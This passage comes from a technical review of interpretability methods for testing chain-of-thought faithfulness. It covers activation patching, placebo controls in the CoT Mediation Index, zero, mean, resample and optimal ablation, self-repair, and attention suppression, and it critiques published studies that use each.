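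Yeo and colleagues also compared patching with SHAP, the method behind CC-SHAP. SHAP estimates the importance of each word by adding and removing words in many combinations, most of which would never appear in ordinary text. They counted how often each method rated the words that differ between the sensible and nonsensical statements as more important, on average, than the rest. Patching did so in nearly 95% of cases with either statement, compared with 12% for SHAP with the sensible statement.

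The comparison is biased towards patching, though. At the input layer, the clean and corrupted runs differ only at the changed words, so a patch at any other position has no effect. In higher layers, the other positions differ only to the extent that attention has carried the change to them. The patching procedure therefore starts from the words it has to find, whereas SHAP does not. The 12% is a fair reason to distrust SHAP on this task, but the 95% is weak evidence that patching measures importance correctly.

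### What the patched run mixes together

All this evidence concerns the questions the model reads in the clean and corrupted runs. But the indirect effect also depends on the patched run, which mixes activations from two questions, as in the earlier patch between the Moon and Earth questions.

How serious the mixture is depends on where the patch goes. At the input layer, if only one word was changed, the patch restores the original question, so the patched run is the same as the clean run. At the last layer, only the final position determines the next token, so patching it copies the clean prediction. The mixture arises in the layers between, which is also where researchers hope to learn how the model processes the question. Yeo and colleagues' scores changed little when they patched about ten neighbouring layers together, but this variant also mixes the two questions.

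Replacing words instead of adding noise removes one source of unnatural activations but leaves another, the patching itself. Causal Faithfulness's claim to avoid off-distribution problems holds for its inputs but hasn't been tested for its patched runs.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patch the reasoning itself. Their With-CoT run $x_c$ contains a question, some reasoning and an answer. Their No-CoT run $x_{\neg c}$ contains only the question and the answer. They take the activations at the reasoning positions of the With-CoT run, overwrite them with activations from the No-CoT run, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. For layer $\ell$ and the set of reasoning positions $\mathcal{C}$, the drop is

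$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cot},\ell} = \max\bigl(0,\; \log P(y \mid x_c) - \log P(y \mid \mathrm{patch}_{\mathcal{C}}(x_c, x_{\neg c}))\bigr)$$

Any patch might disturb the model, whatever information it removes. To estimate this general disturbance, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add a placebo, a patch of the same kind at equally many random positions $\mathcal{N}$ outside the reasoning:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ctrl},\ell} = \max\bigl(0,\; \log P(y \mid x_c) - \log P(y \mid \mathrm{patch}_{\mathcal{N}}(x_c, x_{\neg c}))\bigr)$$

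They average the placebo drop over several random draws, eight by default. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) then compares the two drops:

$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\mathrm{cot},\ell} - \Delta_{\mathrm{ctrl},\ell})}{\max(\Delta_{\mathrm{cot},\ell} + \Delta_{\mathrm{ctrl},\ell},\; 0.001)}$$

If the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, the index is zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call $1 - \mathrm{CMI}_\ell$ the bypass score, because a high value is meant to indicate that the answer does not pass through the reasoning.

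Two cases show how the placebo changes the reading. Suppose the reasoning patch causes a drop of 2.0, which divides the answer's probability by about 7.4. With a placebo drop of 0.1, the index is

$$\frac{2.0 - 0.1}{2.0 + 0.1} = \frac{1.9}{2.1} \approx 0.90$$

With a placebo drop of 1.5, it is

$$\frac{2.0 - 1.5}{2.0 + 1.5} = \frac{0.5}{3.5} \approx 0.14$$

The bypass score in the second case is 0.86, even though removing the reasoning states hurt the answer just as much as in the first. The scores differ because almost any patch at this layer hurts the answer in the second case. The model may still rely heavily on the reasoning, but this test can't determine whether it does. A reader who sees only the score would conclude that the model bypasses its reasoning, so researchers should report both drops alongside it.

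The ratio can also exaggerate small effects. A reasoning drop of only 0.001 in the answer's probability gives an index of 1 if there is no placebo drop.

### Results by model

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues computed the index on 20 prompts from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps. A layer counts as active when its index is above zero.

| Model | Mean CMI over all layers | Share of layers active per prompt |
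|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

(The original table also lists phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, but with identical values in every column, which suggests a copying error.)

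Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores far higher than phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference. That is possible, but the evidence is one pair of models and 20 prompts.

The averages are also hard to compare. A model that uses the reasoning at two of its 36 layers, with an index of 0.9 at each, has a mean of only 0.05. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain that such a low mean need not indicate weak dependence, because attention may copy the relevant information from the reasoning to other positions in an early layer. Patching the reasoning positions in a later layer then changes nothing, even if the answer depends entirely on the copied information. They therefore take a low value to mean that the reasoning positions no longer matter at that layer. They also acknowledge that patching can push the model off-distribution,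 and that subtracting the placebo may not remove the whole effect.

Another difficulty is that the prompts contain no reasoning written by the model. The StrategyQA prompts contain facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, so the test measures how a model uses supplied text, much as a text-edit test with inserted sentences does. The prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, have only the phrase "Let's think step by step" between the question and the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report nearly total bypass on this set, but its prompts contain no reasoning to bypass.

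On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prompts do include a worked solution. The index for DialoGPT-large ranged from 0 on five of the 20 problems to 0.868 on one. However, given only the question, this model assigned every correct answer a probability below 1%, so the test examined what supports answers that the model would hardly ever give by itself.

### Whether the placebo matches the real patch

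An ideal placebo would do everything the real patch does except remove the reasoning. It would replace the same number of activations, move them just as far relative to their natural spread, and leave the rest of the run just as coherent. The placebo in the CoT Mediation Index matches only the number of positions.

The placebo patch may often have exactly zero effect. The With-CoT and No-CoT prompts both start with the same question, and activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the two runs have identical activations throughout the question. A placebo patch there overwrites each activation with a copy of itself, which doesn't disturb the model and so can't show how fragile it is. Placebo patches after the reasoning do change activations, so the measured control drop depends partly on how many of the random positions fall there.

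Aligning the two runs raises another problem. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues copy activations between positions with the same index, although the No-CoT prompt is much shorter. Imagine a question of 20 tokens, reasoning of 100 tokens and an answer line of 5 tokens:

| Positions | With-CoT run | No-CoT run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Question | Question |
| 21–25 | Start of the reasoning | Answer line |
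| 26–120 | Rest of the reasoning | Nothing |
| 121–125 | Answer line | Nothing |

The first five reasoning positions receive activations from the line that states the answer. These activations might make the answer more probable, but the formula records any increase as a drop of zero. The other 95 positions have no counterpart, and the published description of the method doesn't specify what fills them. A placebo also can't use 100 different positions outside the reasoning, because there are only 25.

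An idle placebo makes the index too high, whereas reasoning positions that keep their original activations, or receive the answer, make it too low. Without more detail about the alignment, neither a high nor a low value is easy to interpret.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe a further check that fills the reasoning positions with random noise and recomputes the index. They expect a low value if the index is specific to reasoning. But noise removes the reasoning along with everything else at those positions, so if the model depends on the reasoning, its answer should get worse and the index should be high.

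A better placebo would use two prompts of equal length. The first could contain the reasoning next to an irrelevant passage of the same length, and the second could replace each with different text of that length. Patching the irrelevant passage would then change as many activations as patching the reasoning, and each replacement would be an activation the model produced at the same position in the other prompt. The researcher could also measure how far each patch moves the activations and compare only patches of similar size.

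### Moving reasoning states into a direct-answer run

The index measures whether an answer gets worse without the reasoning states. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) test whether one such state is enough to produce a correct answer. They gave two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the final number only. They then copied the activation of a single token in the model's own chain of thought to the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

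This design avoids the alignment problem, because each patch has one source and one destination. It also uses reasoning that the model wrote itself.

With the direct prompt, LLaMA solved 8.7% of the problems and Qwen 19.8%. With a chain of thought, they solved 84.6% and 89.2%, respectively. At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% and 99.7% of the problems, including many where the chain had ended in a wrong answer.

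The figures above 99% are less impressive given the number of attempts. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers. For a 170-token chain in LLaMA, which has 32 layers, that is about 2,700 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, more than 99% of such problems would still have at least one success.

The success rates of individual patches are more informative. In LLaMA, they ranged from 19.6% in the early layers to 31.4% in the middle layers, well above the 8.7% for the unpatched prompt. These rates show that reasoning states can help a direct-answer run, but it is less clear what the states contribute.

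Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the states contain information that solves the problem. A patch could also work by making the model ignore the instruction to give only a number. The model can still read the question, so once it starts to write out steps it can solve the problem afresh. Several of their results fit this explanation:

- States from the first quarter of the chain worked best, with a success rate of 33.6% in LLaMA compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, although the model has computed less by then.
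- When a patch led LLaMA to write out full reasoning, 62.5% of the answers were correct. When it led to a bare answer, only 10.8% were.
- In one problem about calories, the chain had wrongly arrived at 240 grams. A state from the word "each" at layer 3 made the model write a new solution, which reached the correct 48 grams.

Their control replaces the patched state with a random vector of the same length, or with one that partly keeps the original direction. They applied it to about 65,000 patches that had originally succeeded in LLaMA. At a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original, 67.0% of the patches still produced the right answer, compared with 20.7% for a completely random direction.

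This result rules out the possibility that any vector of the right length would work as well. A reasoning state from any other problem still might, since Mehrafarin and colleagues did not try states from other problems. A real reasoning state is also natural in the run it came from, whereas a random direction probably resembles nothing the model produces at that layer, and some of the random patches may have failed simply for that reason.

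Even a completely convincing control would not establish faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns how the model produced its answer in the original run. If the original chain ended in a wrong answer, the model did not use the state to reach the right answer in that run.

### Directions built from successful patches

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extend the experiment to 25 tasks, including logic, dates and common sense. They call a reasoning state "recovering" if patching it into the direct-answer run gives the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the states in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen were recovering.

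For each question, they average the recovering states into a vector $c^+$ and the failed states into a vector $c^-$. Once, before the model starts to write, they rotate the last activation of the direct-answer prompt to point along a chosen vector, keeping its original length. The table gives the mean accuracy over all tasks.

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer prompt, no rotation | 46% | 52% |
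| Chain of thought, no rotation | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards $c^+$ | 80% | 82% |
| Rotation towards $c^+ - 0.5c^-$ | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards $c^-$ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation towards the average direction of the task | 46% | 50% |

The last two rows are controls. The failed states come from the same chain and layer as the recovering ones, and the two averages point in similar directions, so the 9% and 16% show that not just any average of states from the chain would help. The task average tests the concern about the earlier study. If recovering states helped only by making the model reason step by step, a direction shared by the whole task should also have raised accuracy, but it did not. Most of the gain must therefore come from something specific to the question, at least in the late layers that Mehrafarin and Konstas used.

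That something could be the answer itself. The labels depend on the correct answer, so for a question whose answer is "Yes", the recovering states are by definition those that made the model answer "Yes". Averaging them may produce a vector that pushes the model towards "Yes" and has little to do with solving the question. On questions with only two answers, the low accuracy for the failed states also suggests this. A vector that merely lacked the solution should not do much worse than guessing, unless it stops the model from giving a readable answer.

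The explanation is less obvious for arithmetic problems, which have no fixed list of answers. The rotated models wrote out short calculations for these problems. A researcher could test the explanation directly by building a direction from states that led to one particular wrong answer. If the model then gave that answer just as reliably, the 85% would measure how easily a researcher can steer the model and would be little evidence of what its reasoning contained.

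An activation can also be unnatural when its length is preserved. The vector $c^+ - 0.5c^-$ subtracts one average from another, so it may point outside the range of directions the model produces. Length seems to matter little, since accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% when Mehrafarin and Konstas inserted the vector at lengths from half to four times the original. The random vectors in the earlier study matched the real states only in length, which hardly affects the outcome, at least in these late layers. Direction and timing matter much more. A full rotation towards $c^+$ at every generated token, instead of once at the start, reduced accuracy to 6% in both models.

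### Controls with states from another question

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, included the control that the GSM8K study lacked. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 32 simple word problems from the SVAMP dataset. They patched the outputs of attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention in each layer) rather than whole activations.

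For each token in the chain of thought, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the run without reasoning, at the position just after "The answer is". Patching a single head had no meaningful effect, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched all the chosen heads together.

They measured success with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and about 0.693 when they do not overlap. Before patching, the average divergence between the runs with and without reasoning was 0.3865. Patching the selected heads with outputs from the same problem's reasoning lowered it to 0.2415.

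In the cross-question control, the outputs came from the reasoning for a different, randomly chosen problem. These also moved the model towards its behaviour with reasoning, though on average less than the problem's own outputs did. For some problems they moved it further. In one addition problem, the divergence after patching was 0.4047 with the problem's own outputs and 0.1864 with those from another problem.

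This control separates information about a specific problem from signals that any reasoning would supply. States from the same problem have a stronger average effect, which suggests that patching transfers some problem-specific information. But states from other problems also have an effect, so part of the apparent recovery does not depend on the content of the reasoning under test. In a faithfulness test, only the difference between these two effects would count as evidence that the answer depends on the chain's content.

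In another control, patching in randomly generated outputs did not reproduce the improvement, so an arbitrary disturbance is not enough to cause it. But like the random vectors in the GSM8K study, these outputs may not resemble anything the heads naturally produce. The cross-question control is stricter because its outputs come from real reasoning.

Dura and colleagues also set the output of the selected heads to zero while the model wrote its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 65.63% to 0%. Removing equally many random heads lowered it to 37.50%, so much of the loss could come from removing that many heads, whichever they are. Removing a third set, the heads that had responded most to random outputs, lowered accuracy to 12.50%, which is only four more correct answers out of 32 than with the selected heads removed. The heads selected for reasoning may therefore be largely the ones where any disturbance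 does the most harm. Removing them also reduced accuracy on plain sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34.38% to 9.38%, so they do more than support written reasoning. An output of zero may also be a value that the later layers never receive in an ordinary run.

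## What to put in place of an ablated activation

Dura and colleagues removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero, which is one of several ways to ablate part of a model. The choice matters because later layers use the replacement value in their own computations.

### Four kinds of ablation

Let $A(x)$ be the output of a component $A$ on the input $x$, and let $M(x; a)$ be the model's prediction when a researcher replaces that output with $a$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare these methods, among others:

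| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Does it matter how the output differs from its average? |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ | Does it matter that the output comes from this input and not another? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,[L(M(X; a), M(X))]$ | How well could the model do if the output were always the same? |

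Here $X$ and $X'$ are inputs drawn independently from the same set of questions, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, and $L$ measures how far the new prediction is from the original prediction, $M(X)$.

None of these replacements depends on the current input. Li and Janson also consider counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from a reworded version of the same question. It removes less, because the two versions share most of their content.

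Zero and mean ablation can give very different results. If a component's output varies between 9 and 11, mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation also removes the constant 10 that later layers may rely on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. But mean ablation may change too little to be informative. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore relies on zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

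### Three objections to zero and mean ablation

Resample ablation is central to causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation of which parts of a model matter and what each one represents. Researchers swap activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference, and check whether the model performs as well as before. For instance, if an activation represents only whether a place has air, the activation from a question about Mercury should work equally well in the Moon question. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, its activation can come from any input.

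*Causal Scrubbing* argues that zero and mean ablation take the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way. For example, a component might output +1 for places with air and -1 for places without, each equally often. Its mean output is then 0, so both methods insert 0, a value the component never outputs.

They also object that the effect on performance is unpredictable, because training never had to make the model behave sensibly at such a value. Suppose a later layer adds $2(1 - s^2)$ to a numerical prediction. On natural inputs $s$ is always +1 or -1, so this term is zero and $s$ has no influence through it. Setting $s$ to 0 raises every prediction by 2, which makes the model perfect if its predictions were 2 too low and doubles its error if they were 2 too high. Resampling $s$ keeps the term at zero and correctly shows no effect.

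Their remaining objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation on which the model may depend. They describe a model trained with dropout, which switches off random parts during training. Such a model may learn to use a backup when another part is silent. Let $t$ be a backup that always equals $s$ on natural inputs, and let a later layer compute

$$s + (1 - s^2)\,t$$

On natural inputs the second term is zero, so the result comes entirely from $s$. If $s$ is set to 0, the result is $t$, which has the same value, so $s$ looks unused. Resampling $s$ gives the wrong sign half the time, which reveals that the result depends on $s$.

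### When resampling creates a mismatch

Like other patched activations, resampled values may each be natural but not fit the rest of the run. On natural inputs, $s$ and $t$ always agree, but if a researcher resamples only $s$, they disagree half the time. A later layer that adds them then sometimes gets 0, although on natural inputs it only gets +2 or -2.

This can create an effect where none exists naturally. If the later layer computes $(s - t)^2$, the result is 0 in every natural run but 4 in half of the resampled runs.

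Taking both values from a single other input keeps them consistent with each other, but the researcher has to know which components belong together. "Causal Scrubbing" treats joint and separate resampling as tests of slightly different hypotheses. It advises against resampling every unimportant part separately, because the model's activations should keep some of their usual correlations, though it leaves open which ones matter.

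Li and Janson argue that nearly any change to a component takes the model off-distribution, because the component's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of other components. They therefore ask only whether the replacement passes false information to the later computation.

### When resampling inserts information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can reduce performance, deletion and spoofing. Resample ablation does both. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may conflict with information from the other components.

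They illustrate this with a model that relies on one component to distinguish between two inputs. Suppose the two are equally common and the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%. Without the component's information, it should give each answer 50%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this prediction and the original is 0.64, where zero would mean they were identical. If the component's value comes from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer 99%, and the divergence is 4.50. Resampling does this half the time and changes nothing otherwise, so its average divergence is 2.25, about three and a half times the divergence from deleting the information.

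This objection applies even when the replacement is natural and fits the rest of the run, but how much it matters depends on what is being tested. Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test the claim that a component doesn't matter. If the claim is true, replacing the component's value with one from another input should do no harm, so a push towards a wrong answer is evidence against the claim. But the size of the push is a poor measure of how much the model relies on the component, because it includes the damage from the false information.

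Researchers can also check how the answer changes when they insert an activation from another input. If the model switches to the other input's answer, the component probably carries information about the answer. If the output becomes incoherent, a mismatch between the inserted activation and the model's other activations is more likely.

Inserted information can help a model as well as mislead it. In an example from the work on causal scrubbing, a model has to guess an unpredictable binary digit. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model declines to answer. A researcher might wrongly hypothesize that the model knows the answer in hard rounds. To test this, the researcher replaces each hard round with another round in which the model supposedly gives the same, correct answer. Half of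 the replacements are easy rounds, selected because the model's guess there happens to match the correct answer. This selection gives the model information it didn't have, and its average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 points. A researcher who checks only whether performance survives would accept the false hypothesis.

### Optimal ablation

To address spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that changes the model's predictions least. The effect of a random replacement is an average over its possible values, so it can't be lower than the effect of the best single value. Optimal ablation therefore never shows a larger effect than zero, mean or resample ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing.

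No formula gives the best constant, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that analyse models' internals, starts with the mean, adjusts it for up to 1,000 training steps, and keeps the version that does best on separate validation data.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation. Resampling made a typical component look more than five times as important as optimal ablation did.

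They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the one from counterfactual ablation, which in this task replaces only the names. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero. This supports optimal ablation only as far as one trusts counterfactual ablation, since nobody knows the components' true importance.

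A smaller effect is not always a more accurate one. The table applies the methods to the three computations above, with $t = s$ on natural inputs:

| Later computation | Does $s$ affect the natural result? | Zero or mean ablation of $s$ | Resample ablation of $s$ | Optimal ablation of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2(1 - s^2)$ | No | Result changes from 0 to 2 | No change | No change |
| $s + (1 - s^2)t$ | Yes | No change | Wrong sign half the time | No change |
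| $(s - t)^2$ | No | Result changes from 0 to 1 | Result changes from 0 to 4 half the time | Result changes from 0 to 1 |

No method is right in every row. In the second row, optimal ablation misses a real dependence because its search finds 0, the value that activates the backup. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may elicit mechanisms the model did not previously use, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task because the redundancy would waste capacity.

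The best constant also depends on the set of questions. If the answer to every question is "No", a constant that always leads to "No" makes even a decisive component look irrelevant. For a single question, the best constant is the original activation, so the effect is always zero. A faithfulness test of one chain of thought would therefore need a reference set of questions with varied answers.

### How far conclusions depend on the method

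The choice of ablation can change what researchers conclude about a circuit, a small set of connections that supposedly accounts for a behaviour. They measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the model still reproduces its original predictions. (This differs from the faithfulness of a chain of thought.)

Li and Janson searched for the best circuits in GPT-2 small under four ablation methods. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the task with names, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

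They also assessed circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade circuit on the task with names, and 42% lower on a task about years. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the handmade one had losses 84 to 85% lower on the first task and 70 to 84% lower on the second. A handmade circuit can therefore look close to the best possible or quite poor, depending on what replaces the ablated activations.

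In more recent comparisons, results also depend on the replacement. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) evaluates methods for ranking the parts of a model by importance. Gradient-based methods that did well when the researchers swapped activations between inputs did much less well under zero ablation, although the paper's own method did well in both settings. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component group had the largest effect on factual recall in GPT-2 small under swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation, but the size of the measured effects varied. The most important component may therefore be fairly easy to identify. A test that counts a step as used only when its effect exceeds a threshold is more sensitive to the choice of replacement, because that choice can determine whether the effect exceeds the threshold.

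### Self-repair

Even with a suitable replacement, ablating a component that the model used can have little effect. Later layers can compensate for the ablated part, which is called self-repair or the hydra effect. The backup $t$ is a simple example. It lets the model reach the answer without $s$, but the model may still have used $s$ in the original run.

Resampling avoids activating this backup because $s$ stays active, but it can miss other kinds of redundancy. If three components produce the same signal and a later layer uses the majority signal, resampling any one of them changes nothing, although all three contributed. Researchers have to ablate them together to see the effect.

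In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found signs of such redundancy in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. While the model solved 32 mathematics problems, they ablated "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences in the chain of thought. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads from the same layers.

Ablating 128 of the model's 1,920 heads did not significantly change accuracy, whether they were receiver heads or control heads. Ablating 512 reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% for receiver heads and to 37.3% for control heads, a significant difference. A researcher who stopped at 128 might have concluded that receiver heads play no special role.

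Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long chains give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing parts. They don't report which value replaced the heads' outputs. This matters because the control heads account for about three quarters of the fall, and some of that may be damage from the replacement itself.

### Suppressing attention to a reasoning step

Tests of individual reasoning steps also require choosing a replacement. Many leave the step's activations in place and block later tokens from attending to them.

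At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to every token it can read, and the weights add up to 1. Each token $j$ supplies a vector $v_j$, and the head adds up these vectors in proportion to their weights $p_j$. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes what happens when researchers set the weights of a step $S$ to zero. The remaining weights grow so that they again add up to 1:

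$$\sum_j p_j v_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\sum_{j \notin S} p_j v_j}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

Suppose a head in the Moon example gives the step about air a weight of 0.6, the question 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Suppressing the step raises the weight on the question to 0.75 and on everything else to 0.25. More signal from the rest of the text replaces the signal from the step, so the test measures how the model would continue if it relied on the rest of the text.

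The remaining weights here grow by a factor of 2.5. If the step had held 0.9 of the attention, they would have grown tenfold. Suppressing a step that receives more attention therefore disturbs the model more, whatever the step contains. A good control would suppress an irrelevant passage that receives the same amount of attention.

Bogdan and colleagues introduced this test for whole sentences. They masked one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head, and kept the text of the chain fixed. They then measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed in each later sentence. They don't specify what happened to the remaining attention weights, but masking normally rescales them as described above. They tested this on 20 chains of thought from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems, with an average length of 144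 sentences.

In one chain of thought, the model converts a number from base 16 to decimal, gets 419,430, later decides to check the conversion, and then confirms it. Suppressing the sentence that states the result markedly affected both the decision to check and the confirmation. These links make sense, but they come from a single example that Bogdan and colleagues chose to illustrate the method.

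### Agreement with resampling the text

Bogdan and colleagues state that the test assumes that the model's next-token predictions capture the meaning of a sentence and that the suppression does not cause problematic off-distribution behaviour. Resampling the text needs neither assumption, so they used it as a check. They had the model write 100 continuations with a given sentence in place and 100 from just before it, and recorded how often the content of each later sentence reappeared.

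The two measures agreed only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, and it was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects, which pass through other sentences. That could reasonably explain some of the disagreement, but unnatural activations would also weaken the correlation, and we can't separate the two causes using these figures. Some of the agreement may come from distance, since a sentence probably affects its neighbours most by either measure.

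The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence for the assumption about off-distribution behaviour. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that suppression effectively makes the model process out-of-distribution information.

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *KisMATH*, nevertheless cite the assumption as Bogdan and colleagues' assertion. They suppressed attention to mathematical expressions in the reasoning for 1,671 problems and tested 15 open models. Suppressing the expressions that link the question to the answer made the models less certain of the answer. *KisMATH* concludes that these expressions contribute causally to the answer. As with patching, the size of the change is informative only when compared with a placebo, in this case equally heavy suppression elsewhere in the same reasoning.

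### What suppression leaves in place

Suppression can also miss a real influence, because information from the step may reach the answer by another route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes such a route in models that process images and text. When researchers block only the answer position from attending to the question, tokens between the two can still attend to the question and pass on its content. Masking the step from all later tokens, as Bogdan and colleagues do, blocks this route. The method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* blocks it only partly, since its calculation omits how removing a step changes the activations of later steps.

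Information from a suppressed step can also reach the model through later sentences, which were written with that step in context. If the next sentence in the Moon example says "so the sound cannot travel", the model can still read the consequence of the suppressed step. Saha and colleagues' claim that suppression cuts off all information from the suppressed tokens is therefore true of the activations but not of the text. In their experiments, OpenAI's o3 had written all the reasoning, so, as with the CoT Mediation Index, the results mainly show how models use supplied text.

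*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem of later text in one experiment by having the model write a new continuation with the suppression active throughout, so the new sentences can't draw directly on the suppressed span. The paper also cautions that a high importance score means only that the predictions changed for a later step or the answer, and that the answer may be just as accurate as before.

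A sentence's position can also distort its score, because an early sentence has more later tokens to influence. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses suppression to decide how to shrink reasoning models, tries to correct for this by subtracting the average score of all earlier sentences. The printed formula seems to increase the advantage of early sentences instead. If three sentences have raw scores of 3, 2 and 1, their corrected scores are 3, -1 and -1.5, so the first sentence's lead over the last grows from 2 to 4.5.

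### Redundant steps

Single-step tests can also show no effect when steps are redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from several changes to one step at a time, including deletion and a form of mean ablation. For the mean ablation, the researchers inserted the step into 10 randomly chosen chains of thought and averaged its activations across them. This keeps what the step's own words contribute and removes most of what the model had added from the original context. The paper attributes the negative results to redundancy, because the model can recover the correct answer from other steps.

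Blocking one reasoning step at a time could miss how much a model relies on its reasoning. The model in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reasons in six internal vectors instead of written text. On questions it had answered correctly, blocking the answer position from reading all six vectors and the markers around them reduced accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. Accuracy was 87% when the answer position could read only the first vector, 97% with only the second, and 94% with only the third. Blocking any one of these three would probably have changed little, even though the answer depended almost entirely on the vectors and markers as a group.

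## Telling a right answer from a right mechanism

Redundancy can make a test miss a real dependence. A patch can also cause the opposite error by activating a hidden pathway, which produces the expected answer by a route the model doesn't naturally use. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell which route produced it. Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for such cases is and whether to treat them as errors at all.

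### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations of one component on inputs A and B. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

This patch can change the answer only if the two activations differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to movement along $v$. It can succeed even when the model doesn't use $v$ to carry the information, because $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The activations differ along a disconnected direction, but the later layers ignore it. Movement along a dormant direction would affect the output, but the activations have the same value along it on both inputs. A vector halfway between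 these directions has both properties, although the model uses neither direction to tell the inputs apart.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units that copies a number $x$:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output, while $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction $[1, 1, 0]/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $[1, 0, 1]$ becomes $[3, 2, 1]$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The researcher would expect this output if the direction carried $x$, but $h_3$ still has its old value of 1.

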